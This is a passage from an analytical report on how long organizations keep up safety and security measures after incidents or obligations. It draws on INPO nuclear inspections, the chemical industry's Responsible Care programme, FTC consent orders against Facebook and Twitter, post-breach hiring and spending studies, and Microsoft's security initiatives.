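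An outsider adds the risk of punishment to a company's calculation. With c and b again as a measure's yearly cost and visible yearly benefit, a company that quietly stops applying it saves c − b a year. Let q be the yearly chance that an outsider notices and punishes the company, and let F be the resulting loss, such as a fine or a higher insurance premium. For a company that considers only money, dropping the measure pays if

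c − b > q × F

The second-approval rule costs $2 million a year and has no visible benefit. If a company that drops the rule has a 10% chance each year of being caught and losing $50 million, the expected cost of dropping it is $5 million a year, so the company keeps it. If inspections become rarer and the chance falls to 2%, the expected cost is only $1 million a year, and the company drops the rule even though its legal duty hasn't changed.

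### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

A reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and the US nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, where they watched its operators handle simulated emergencies.

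INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president announced every plant's grade at a private meeting of all the operators' chief executives. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Grades also affect what operators pay for insurance, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less to insure plants with top grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. In 2011, the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not have copies. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, members have instructed INPO to make copies of its evaluation reports available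 to the insurer. The insurer's access has therefore grown since 2011, whereas fading caution would have led operators to restrict it.

If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finds out. INPO's pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the operator's response did not satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the operator's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs, more than three years after the first report.

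Nuclear plant operators have a selfish reason to want strict inspections of their competitors. Joseph Rees made this argument in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. An accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also ties them together financially by making them share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. Devanney argues in a blog post that this made them "the effective insurers of each other". The incentive doesn't depend on anyone remembering Three Mile Island.

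Others credit the operators. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to critical but private reviews, rather than to federal authority or penalties. But other operators are also outsiders to any one company, which cannot end their inspections by itself. The disagreement is over whether peer pressure would be enough without the insurer and the regulator, which it was not at Peach Bottom.

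Every company licensed to run a US nuclear plant has remained a member of INPO, so the arrangement has lasted more than 45 years so far. This is much stronger evidence of its durability than of its effectiveness. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the operators' own teams most of the credit for improved performance. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether industry funding compromises its impartiality.

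INPO has also dropped individual precautions and later resumed them. After failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, it began special reviews in 2004. It suspended the reviews once performance improved, then resumed monitoring the generators in 2016 because problems had increased. A permanent inspector can let a precaution lapse and still be in place to notice when the problem returns.

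### A chemical industry code without sanctions

The chemical industry tried a gentler approach after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989, the main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described the kinds of work companies had to do but set no targets. For example, one code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they had to be.

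One board member called the association's approach to enforcing the codes a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether that was enough. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. The number of companies in the programme rose from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996.

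Members of the programme started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve faster. In the simpler analyses, they improved significantly more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant in analyses that controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit for its members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. In one estimate, yearly reductions sped up after 1990 by about 11 percentage points at non-member companies and about 2 points at members.

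The study did not track how long companies followed each code, and it did not cover accidents or worker safety. But it illustrates the danger of relying on published policies. Companies subscribed to Responsible Care for years, and there was no sign in their emissions that joining had made them more careful.

Responsible Care and INPO differed in more than sanctions. King and Lenox point out that there were far fewer nuclear operators, and that government regulation limited competition between them. The Deepwater Horizon commission cited a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, which credited pressure from executives of leading companies. If that pressure worked, the emissions data up to 1996 don't show it.

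The industry later moved towards outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative responded to the study by saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited the study with helping to improve the programme.

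### Twenty-year orders for Facebook and Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, often settles cases through consent orders, in which a company agrees to a list of duties. The FTC can seek penalties if the company fails to meet them. These orders typically last 20 years, and those issued by federal courts can be permanent, according to *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026).

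The FTC's first order against Facebook became final in August 2012. It prohibited the company from misleading users about privacy and required a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC (2019) alleged that about four months later, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page that told users that apps used by their friends could receive their information. Facebook kept sharing this information with some apps until at least June 2018, even though it had announced in 2014 that it would stop.

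Twitter's first FTC order, from 2011, followed two data breaches. It barred the company from misleading users about security for 20 years and required an independent audit every other year for ten years, as Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter* recounts. The Department of Justice alleged that Twitter nevertheless misled users from May 2013 to September 2019 by asking for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then also using them to target advertising. The FTC said more than 140 million people provided this information.

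| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| First order | August 2012 | March 2011 |
| First alleged breach of the order | About 4 months later | About 26 months later |
| Penalty announced | July 2019 | May 2022 |
| Size of penalty | $5 billion | $150 million |
| End of the replacement order | About 2040 | 2042 |

The replacement orders are stricter. Facebook, now called Meta, must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it. An independent committee of its board oversees privacy, and only that committee can remove the compliance officers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and a false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties. Twitter had to limit employees' access to personal data, assess the risks of new products and report data breaches to the FTC.

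### Paperwork and broken orders

A company can produce the documents an order requires without becoming more careful. Twitter allegedly misused phone numbers during years when about three of its required audits would have fallen due. An auditor who confirms that a company has a security programme may never look at what its advertising team does with users' data.

Facebook's 2019 order is meant to prevent this. The independent assessor must gather and test evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers say. INPO has long avoided checklists for a similar reason. Such rules make empty paperwork less likely, but they also make enforcement more expensive and depend on the assessor's skill.

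A more serious objection is that both companies allegedly broke their orders many years before the orders were due to end. This refutes the simplest version of the view, that caution lasts for the full term of the obligation. Facebook's penalty, F in the inequality above, was large, at about 9% of its 2018 revenue, but it came more than six years after the first alleged breach. Twitter's came nine years after its first alleged breach and amounted to about a dollar per affected user. A manager in 2013 could reasonably have expected to change jobs before any penalty came.

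Still, Twitter's original order would have ended in 2031 and Facebook's in 2032, and breaking them added about a decade of stricter duties for each company. A company that abandons an internal rule faces no such extension.

Defenders of this view can reply that caution lasts only while someone checks and punishes. That claim is more plausible, but it becomes circular if they judge the strength of enforcement by whether the company behaved. A fair test would first record the number of inspections and the penalties collected, then check whether they predict how long safety measures last. It would also have to account for outsiders' tendency to step in after the worst incidents or repeated offences, when companies might have stayed careful for longer anyway.

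### When the enforcer changes

In 2026, X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the FTC to cancel its 2022 order or end it at the close of the year. According to the FTC, the company argued that the order binds a company that no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the failures has left, and that compliance costs millions of dollars for no useful purpose. Polidoro lists staff turnover among the reasons organizations forget, but turnover at X had not ended its duties under the order. Four years after the order, and after a change of owner and name, X was still paying for measures it wanted to drop. Google's BeyondCorp can't show whether enforcement preserves measures a company no longer wants, because Google likes having it.

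The request also shows how politics can shorten an obligation. The FTC approved the 2022 order by four votes to none. By 2026 its members had changed, and X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* lists only two. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reported that 12 states supported the company. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, opposed the request along with 14 other groups. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators warned that accepting X's argument would let companies escape oversight by changing their names. Swift (2026), in *US FTC fields ideologically charged comments for X privacy petition*, called the request "rare" and found a stark ideological divide in the public comments.

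The FTC has become more exposed to elections. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reported. In September, the agency withdrew a policy from the previous administration that required health apps to warn users about breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. INPO is less vulnerable because nuclear operators also answer to one another and to their insurer. This difference matters for any proposed AI law that would rely on a single agency.

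Even so, cancelling an order is harder than dropping an internal rule. X had to give its reasons publicly, and opponents had a chance to respond before the FTC decided. Meta is disputing which outsider oversees its $5 billion settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in November 2026 that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction. If the judge agrees, the FTC could not tighten or relax the settlement by itself, and a change of president would have less effect on how long Meta's duties last.

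## Security hiring and spending after data breaches

Data breaches are common enough for researchers to compare hundreds of companies rather than a few well-known cases. They have found that companies try to hire more security staff and install a wider range of security products after a breach. Some of the difference remains two to four years later. But the studies don't measure the same companies' security effort year after year, so nobody can calculate its half-life from them.

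The evidence also varies in how directly it measures spending. A manager's statement in a survey that the company plans to spend more on security doesn't commit the company to doing so. A job posting is stronger evidence, but the company may never fill the position. An installed product usually means the company has spent money, though it may go unused.

### Job postings in the first six months

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) uses about 200 million US online job postings from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 organizations that had suffered a data breach with 87,628 that had not.

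Looking only at the breached organizations would be misleading because their job postings increased overall. They posted 31% more cybersecurity jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also posted 26% more jobs of all kinds, so cybersecurity's share of their postings rose only from 2.26% to 2.35%.

The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at organizations without a breach from the change at breached organizations over the same period. The difference is the estimated effect of the breach, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Their hiring followed similar trends before the breaches, which makes this assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

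The design is "staggered" because the breaches happened at different times. The researchers counted months from each organization's own breach, so a hiring boom in a single year is unlikely to explain the result. The table shows how much a breach changed an organization's chance of posting at least one job of each kind in a given month.

| | Cybersecurity jobs | Public relations and legal jobs |
|---|---|---|
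| First three months | +1.3 percentage points | +1.5 points |
| Next three months | +3.4 points | +3.9 points |
| Whole six months | +2.1 points | +2.1 points |

These effects are small. About 25% of the breached organizations posted a cybersecurity job in an average month, so an increase of 2.1 percentage points is about a twelfth of the usual level. The researchers later estimated that a breached company was willing to spend about $62,000 more a year on wages for security, public relations and legal workers combined.

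The chance that a company posted a cybersecurity job rose by 3.6 percentage points after hacking or card fraud, while the loss of paper files or portable devices had no significant effect. This difference makes it more likely that the breaches caused the extra hiring, because a company that was simply expanding would have hired after both kinds of breach.

Cybersecurity hiring showed no clear change in the first two months after a breach. From the third month, breached organizations were about three percentage points more likely to post a cybersecurity job, and the effect was still growing when the data ended after six months. An earlier version of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that companies looked for public relations workers sooner than for security workers. In the 2022 version, both kinds of hiring rose at about the same time.

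Job postings count new vacancies rather than people employed, so even a longer series of them would not directly measure how long caution lasts. On average, breached organizations posted about 0.4 extra cybersecurity jobs a month, or between two and three over six months. If a company fills two extra positions and then returns to its usual rate of hiring, its security team stays two people larger for as long as the company replaces those who leave.

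Job postings can also overstate or understate a company's response to a breach. *Learning from Digital Failures* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) examines the replacement of chief technology officers as a response to breaches. If lower-ranking staff also lose their jobs, some postings only refill their positions. A company that hires an outside security firm may post no jobs at all.

### Public attention and the choice of whom to hire

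Companies responded more strongly to breaches that received heavy news coverage, as we would expect if caution depends on attention. After these breaches, the chance of posting a cybersecurity job rose by 6.6 percentage points, while public relations and legal hiring did not change significantly. After breaches with little coverage, both kinds of hiring rose slightly. Bana and colleagues found much the same when they measured attention by Google searches, with cybersecurity hiring rising by 6.0 percentage points after the most-searched breaches.

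The most heavily covered breaches may also have been the most serious, in which case companies might have hired more people even without the publicity. Very large breaches did get far more coverage, but among breaches of up to a million records, coverage had little to do with size. This makes it more plausible, though not certain, that publicity itself increased hiring, because the number of records is only a rough measure of severity.

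Public interest in breaches faded well before security hiring rose. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun (2021) tracked Google searches around 58 breaches at large listed companies in the United States. Searches combining a company's name with terms such as "hacking" jumped in the week of the announcement. They were still somewhat elevated the next week, but no longer clearly above normal the week after. The organizations in the hiring study did not increase their cybersecurity postings until the third month.

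The two samples differ, and recruitment takes time, so companies may have decided to hire while attention was at its peak. Still, the comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the view that caution fades, in which effort falls as soon as the public loses interest. Attention may affect the size of the response even if the response outlasts it.

Bana and colleagues can't tell whether fading attention eventually causes cybersecurity hiring to fall, because they measured attention only in the month of the announcement and their data end while hiring is still rising. Researchers could test this better by following companies for several years and checking whether hiring falls faster at those that drop out of the news sooner.

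### Security products two to four years after an attack

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and examines installed products instead of job postings. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock an organization's data and demand payment to unlock it. The researchers identified 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed such an attack in 2019 or 2020. They matched each with an organization of similar size in the same industry that was not on the list of victims, then compared both groups' security products in 2018 and 2022.

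The main measures are of breadth, the number of different kinds of protection an organization has. One counts how many of the five security functions defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology the organization covers: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Another counts how many of 12 categories of product it has. A third counts only the four categories the researchers consider most important: firewalls, access management, protection for individual devices, and software that collects and analyses security alerts.

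| Average number covered | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Extra increase at attacked organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions (of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories (of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |

In the first row, attacked organizations added 0.88 functions and the others added 0.42. The difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two increases, about 0.47 (the subtraction is slightly off because the figures are rounded). Without the comparison group, an analyst would have attributed all 0.88 to the attacks, almost twice as much. All three differences in the table are statistically significant.

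The average number of security products rose from about 2.4 to 6.5 at attacked organizations and from 2.5 to 5.1 at others, but the figures varied too much to rule out chance as the reason for the larger increase. There was clearer evidence that attacked organizations filled gaps in their protection, though on average they still covered fewer than half of the five functions in 2022.

Attacked organizations also moved towards the largest security vendors and towards "platform" vendors, which sell products in several categories. Part of this was catching up, since the comparison group used 37% more products from platform vendors than the attacked group did in 2018, and the two groups were almost level by 2022. Hajizada and colleagues can't tell whether the larger vendors' products were better.

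Changing vendors is hard to reverse, so if breaches do cause permanent changes, this should be one of them. A database of installed products would not show whether a company also kept measures that are easy to drop, such as an extra approval step.

The 2022 data were collected roughly two to four years after the organizations were attacked, so they rule out the possibility that all of the extra protection disappeared within months. But a single measurement after the attacks can't show whether protection was still growing in 2022 or had already fallen from a higher peak. An organization that covered four functions in 2021 and then dropped two would look the same as one that had slowly built up to two.

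The database also has figures for 2020. The researchers didn't use them, partly because they often knew only the year of an attack and so couldn't tell whether a 2020 figure came before or after an attack that year. This problem doesn't affect organizations attacked in 2019, so their 2020 figures could provide a second measurement after the attack and a first indication of whether protection later declined.

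### Share prices recover, but company budgets change

Investors put little lasting pressure on companies to stay careful. Tosun compared the 58 breached companies with 111 similar ones and found that the breached companies' shares did about 0.9 percentage points worse on the day after the announcement. Returns did not differ significantly after one, three or five years, but the long-term estimates are very imprecise, so a lasting loss or gain is possible. NTU's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026) also reports that share prices tend to recover within days. It adds that companies with credible security after a breach face less long-term company-specific risk, which gives managers some reason to keep up the effort after the share price recovers.

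Tosun also found that, over the three years after a breach, companies spent less on research and development than comparable companies, by about 0.4% of their total assets, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. They were also about six percentage points less likely to pay a dividend. Tosun attributes this to breached companies saving cash because they face more financial risk.

None of this measures security spending. A company may cut research to pay for better protection, or it may cut both. The results for the five years after a breach are also averages over the whole period, so a large cut in the first two years could lower the average even if research spending had fully recovered by the fifth.

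Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, come closer to measuring security spending, though they cover information technology (IT) as a whole. After a breach, companies invested more intensively in IT but reduced new IT investments. The researchers attribute the first change to learning from failure and the second to "threat rigidity", a tendency to resist change when threatened. Both can be forms of caution, but they may not last equally long. Spending on existing systems can produce lasting improvements in protection, while a company that postpones new projects goes without their benefits only until it resumes them.

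### Hospitals that worked more slowly for years

Hospitals provide indirect evidence that security measures can stay in force even when they slow work down. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann studied hospital care after data breaches and concluded that the security measures hospitals introduced may take up valuable time, according to Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019). A stricter login procedure, for example, slightly delays a nurse each time they need a patient's record.

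In the three years after a hospital data breach, patients waited longer for an electrocardiogram, a test used to diagnose heart attacks. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, according to the study's figures as quoted by HIPAA Journal. That increase was nearly as large as the yearly improvement hospitals had been making through better treatment.

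If the new security measures caused the delays, many hospitals kept them for years despite the considerable effect on care. This would be evidence against the idea that companies quickly drop any precaution that slows their work. But the researchers inferred both the role of the security measures and their persistence from the quality of care. Other consequences of a breach, such as staff turnover or disruption while a hospital replaced its computer systems, could also have slowed care.

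Breached hospitals may not have been free to drop their added security measures. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, note that the federal Office for Civil Rights may monitor breached hospitals for several years, and that the changes it requires can take years to complete. Slower care could therefore reflect the regulator's requirements as much as a hospital's own caution.

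Lee and Choi found no significant change in the productivity of California hospitals in the three years after a breach. This doesn't contradict the finding about heart attacks, because they measured productivity by revenue minus the cost of supplies and other materials, which a delayed electrocardiogram would hardly affect. Their estimate also held IT spending constant, so it would miss part of the cost if hospitals responded by spending more on IT. The sample contained only 31 breaches, most of them thefts, which may require fewer changes to computer systems than hacks do.

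The hospital data include IT spending. From 2012 to 2016, average spending on IT staff rose by about 84% at the hospitals that had a breach at some point and by about 24% at the others. The whole difference shouldn't be attributed to the breaches, because the breached hospitals were much larger and many of the breaches happened partway through the period, after some of the growth. The figures also don't separate security staff from other IT workers.

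*Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64% increase in a hospital's yearly advertising spending. Advertising may help the hospital keep its patients, but it doesn't protect their data, so an analyst who counted everything a hospital spent because of a breach would overstate its caution.

### Equifax and T-Mobile

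Bana and colleagues cite Equifax and T-Mobile as companies that faced bad publicity and lawsuits after breaches. Both later publicly committed to spending specific amounts on security, figures that most breached companies don't disclose.

In 2017, hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company. To settle a class action, Equifax agreed in 2019 to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years. Equifax could have met that target by spending $400 million in the first year and $50 million in the last, so the total doesn't show whether its caution faded. "Related technology" may also include systems that Equifax would have replaced anyway.

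T-Mobile, a mobile phone company, disclosed a breach in August 2021 that exposed data on more than 76 million people. In 2022, it agreed to pay $350 million to settle a class action and to spend an additional $150 million on data security and related technology in 2022 and 2023. The company had further breaches in both years. In a 2024 settlement with the Federal Communications Commission, it agreed to invest $15.75 million in security over two years and to pay a penalty of the same size.

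T-Mobile's second commitment, $15.75 million, was about a tenth of the first. Both amounts come from settlements and neither is the company's full security budget, so the difference doesn't show that its caution had fallen by 90%. The $15.75 million may have added to spending that had stayed high since 2022, or it may have replaced spending that had ended.

The repeated breaches also make it impossible to tell how long T-Mobile's response to the first one would have lasted, since each new breach gave the company another reason to spend. Bana and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the first breach at each organization. The problem is harder to avoid over five or ten years, because excluding every company that has a second breach may leave mainly those that stayed careful, which would make caution seem to last longer than it usually does.

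## Microsoft's security drives since 2002

Most studies of breached companies follow them for only a few years, but Microsoft's record is much longer. The company promised in 2002 and again in 2024 to put security ahead of new features, and it backed each promise with different measures.

### A two-month halt in Windows development

In 2001, two worms called Code Red and Nimda spread by themselves through computers running Microsoft software. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* lists them among the attacks that made the company change course. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, emailed all full-time employees about a goal he called "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that "we need to choose security" when faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems.

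The Register, which published the email, suspected a "PR smokescreen". Cherry noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

In the last week of January, a handful of specialists trained 8,500 people who worked on Windows, according to CODE Magazine. On 1 February, everyone stopped their other work and started on threat models, which describe how an attacker could get into a product. Each file in Windows also needed sign-off from a named developer.

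Directions on Microsoft (2002) described the halt as a freeze on new code during February, but it took nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, Abreu reported in *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (2002). That is about $12,000 per engineer. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributed most of the cost to the interruption in writing code. Microsoft evidently didn't rush its engineers back to work. By September, the publicity had subsided, but the company was extending its security training (Fisher, *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*, 2002).

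### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt lets engineers clear a backlog of flaws, but they introduce new ones once they start writing code again. Microsoft therefore turned much of the work done during the halt into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Early versions took shape in late 2003, and senior leaders made it mandatory in 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2014). Microsoft adopted the SDL after two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, caused widespread disruption in 2003.

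Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) applied to products that businesses used, that handled personal information or that regularly connected to the internet. Engineers had to take security training every year. Before writing code, each team decided which kinds of flaw would be serious enough to delay the release, and wrote a threat model. Programmers had to avoid certain dangerous functions and scan their code with automated tools. Testers then fed the program malformed data to see whether it would fail. Before release, security specialists outside the team reviewed the product, and the team needed a plan for handling flaws found later.

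By March 2014, Microsoft had reduced the number of vulnerabilities in its operating systems, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). This comparison over time doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the SDL. The SDL was still in use, in a revised form, when Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounted its history.

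In 2012, Microsoft affirmed its commitment to Trustworthy Computing for the "next decade-plus". In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, it dissolved the Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit and moved most of the staff into its cloud and legal divisions. The move may have brought security specialists closer to the engineers they advised, but it left fewer people whose main job was to object when a product team wanted to cut corners.

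The effects of the 2002 drive seem to have lasted best in the Windows team, where it began. According to a 2024 critique on the blog Unmitigated Risk, that team had continued to do well on security compared with other Microsoft teams. This is one observer's impression, but it would make sense if habits last in the teams that learned them and spread poorly to newer parts of a company.

### The signing key that Microsoft didn't replace

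In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major incidents for the US government, reconstructed the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

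When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a key from 2016 and could forge passes with it. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers also use it to get into the email accounts of companies and government agencies.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one will work. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key was still active two years later, and no automatic alert had warned the responsible teams.

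Each manual replacement risked an outage that customers would notice immediately. The Board describes no similar stop in the automated system, where replacement took little effort. This fits the distinction between easy and burdensome measures.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft learned of the theft from the State Department, which had detected it using logs available only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft also left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months. The Board interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked, so its criticism didn't rest only on hindsight, which makes warning signs easy to find.

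### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, a month after the Board's report came out. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) promised to put security ahead of all other features and to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards security milestones. The announcement incorporated the Board's recommendations, one of which was to hold senior officers accountable.

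That August, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, GeekWire reported. It also appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers to oversee security in its engineering divisions and other key areas, according to TechRepublic.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 22 times the labour 8,500 engineers could provide during the two-month halt of 2002. The comparison is rough because Microsoft did the counting and may have included work it would have done anyway. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected to the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, noting that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products this time. A Microsoft (2026) press release in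 Portugal put the staffing at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers, so staffing showed no sign of decline by then.

The programme had 28 objectives in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three that had reached their target, three that were nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. If the total was still 28, the other ten were in none of these categories. Some of the completed work will be hard to undo. For example, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had shut down 1.4 million unused apps and that phishing-resistant logins covered 99.97% of its user and device combinations.

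These figures measure how widely Microsoft applied its protections, and the company chose both the objectives and the measures. Later incidents provide an outside check. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. In July 2025, hackers attacked organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. That September, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed a flaw in an old part of Microsoft's login system that could have let an attacker impersonate users at almost any customer. Microsoft had fixed the flaw within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

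The two flaws found in 2025 show that the initiative had not yet removed the kind of weakness behind the 2023 intrusion. Microsoft may still have been following its new measures, since a company with that much old code would keep finding serious flaws even if it stayed just as careful.

### What Microsoft kept and what it loosened

The clearest retreat came in November 2025, the month Microsoft published its third progress report. Employee reviews had required staff to describe how their work made the company more secure. Microsoft dropped that question and the security "core priority", according to a column by The Verge's Tom Warren, republished by Digitpatrox as *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Employees still needed "at least one goal focused on security". People Matters described the change more favourably, noting that security was the only required priority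 left. The new rule is weaker, because setting a goal is less demanding than describing what one has done, but Microsoft kept security in the reviews.

The programme has also continued after a change of leadership. In February 2026, its leader, Charlie Bell, moved to a role in engineering quality, and Hayete Gallot took over Microsoft's security business. Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, called security and quality core priorities. That sounds less absolute than the older slogan, "above all else", which Microsoft was still using in July.

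That month, Microsoft cut several hundred jobs in its security business, The Next Web reported in *Microsoft is rebuilding its security business around AI, and cutting hundreds*. That business sells security products, so the cuts are not evidence that Microsoft was protecting itself less.

| Measure | Started | What became of it | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in Windows development | February 2002 | Ended after the security review | Nearly 2 months |
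| Promise to choose security over features | January 2002 | Never withdrawn, but Microsoft was not consistently following it by 2021 | No clear end date |
| Trustworthy Computing group | 2002 | Dissolved as a separate unit in September 2014 | About 12 years |
| Security Development Lifecycle | 2004 | Revised and still in use in 2022 | At least 17 years |
| Secure Future Initiative | November 2023 | Still running in July 2026 | At least 32 months |
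| Security milestones in senior leaders' pay | May 2024 | No announced end | Unknown |
| Security question in every review | August 2024 | Replaced by a required security goal in November 2025 | About 15 months |
| Deputy security officers | By September 2024 | Still in place in July 2026 | At least 21 months |

The SDL is the best evidence here for permanent change. It outlived the group that promoted it, and no regulator had ordered Microsoft to adopt it. The promise to choose security over features did not last as well. It was supposed to guide thousands of decisions, and Microsoft could ignore it in any one of them without formally dropping it. When Nadella told employees in 2024 to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, he was repeating an instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

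Outside pressure mattered more in the second drive. The Review Board had no power to fine Microsoft, yet the company linked leaders' pay to security only after the Board had published its criticism. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and Microsoft loosened its reviews ten months later. The enforcement view would predict this, but Microsoft removed its diversity priority at the same time and described the whole change as a simplification. The drive continued after the dismissals, with the deputy officers and most of the engineering work still in place.

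### Did Microsoft forget, or did the threats change?

One possible explanation for the 2023 crisis is that Microsoft still followed the lessons of 2002, but its old measures no longer covered the main danger. The earlier worms had exploited flaws in software on customers' computers, whereas in 2023 spies used a stolen key to enter an online service that Microsoft ran itself. The SDL mainly governed how engineers designed and tested products, and even a perfect review before release would not ensure that someone replaced a key years later.

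Microsoft had more than ten years before 2023 to address this threat in the design of its systems, so the objection is only partly right. The Board reports that researchers linked the same hackers to the 2009 attack on Google and to a 2011 theft of login secrets from the security company RSA. Google redesigned its network after the 2009 attack, and the Board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address such threats in their system designs.

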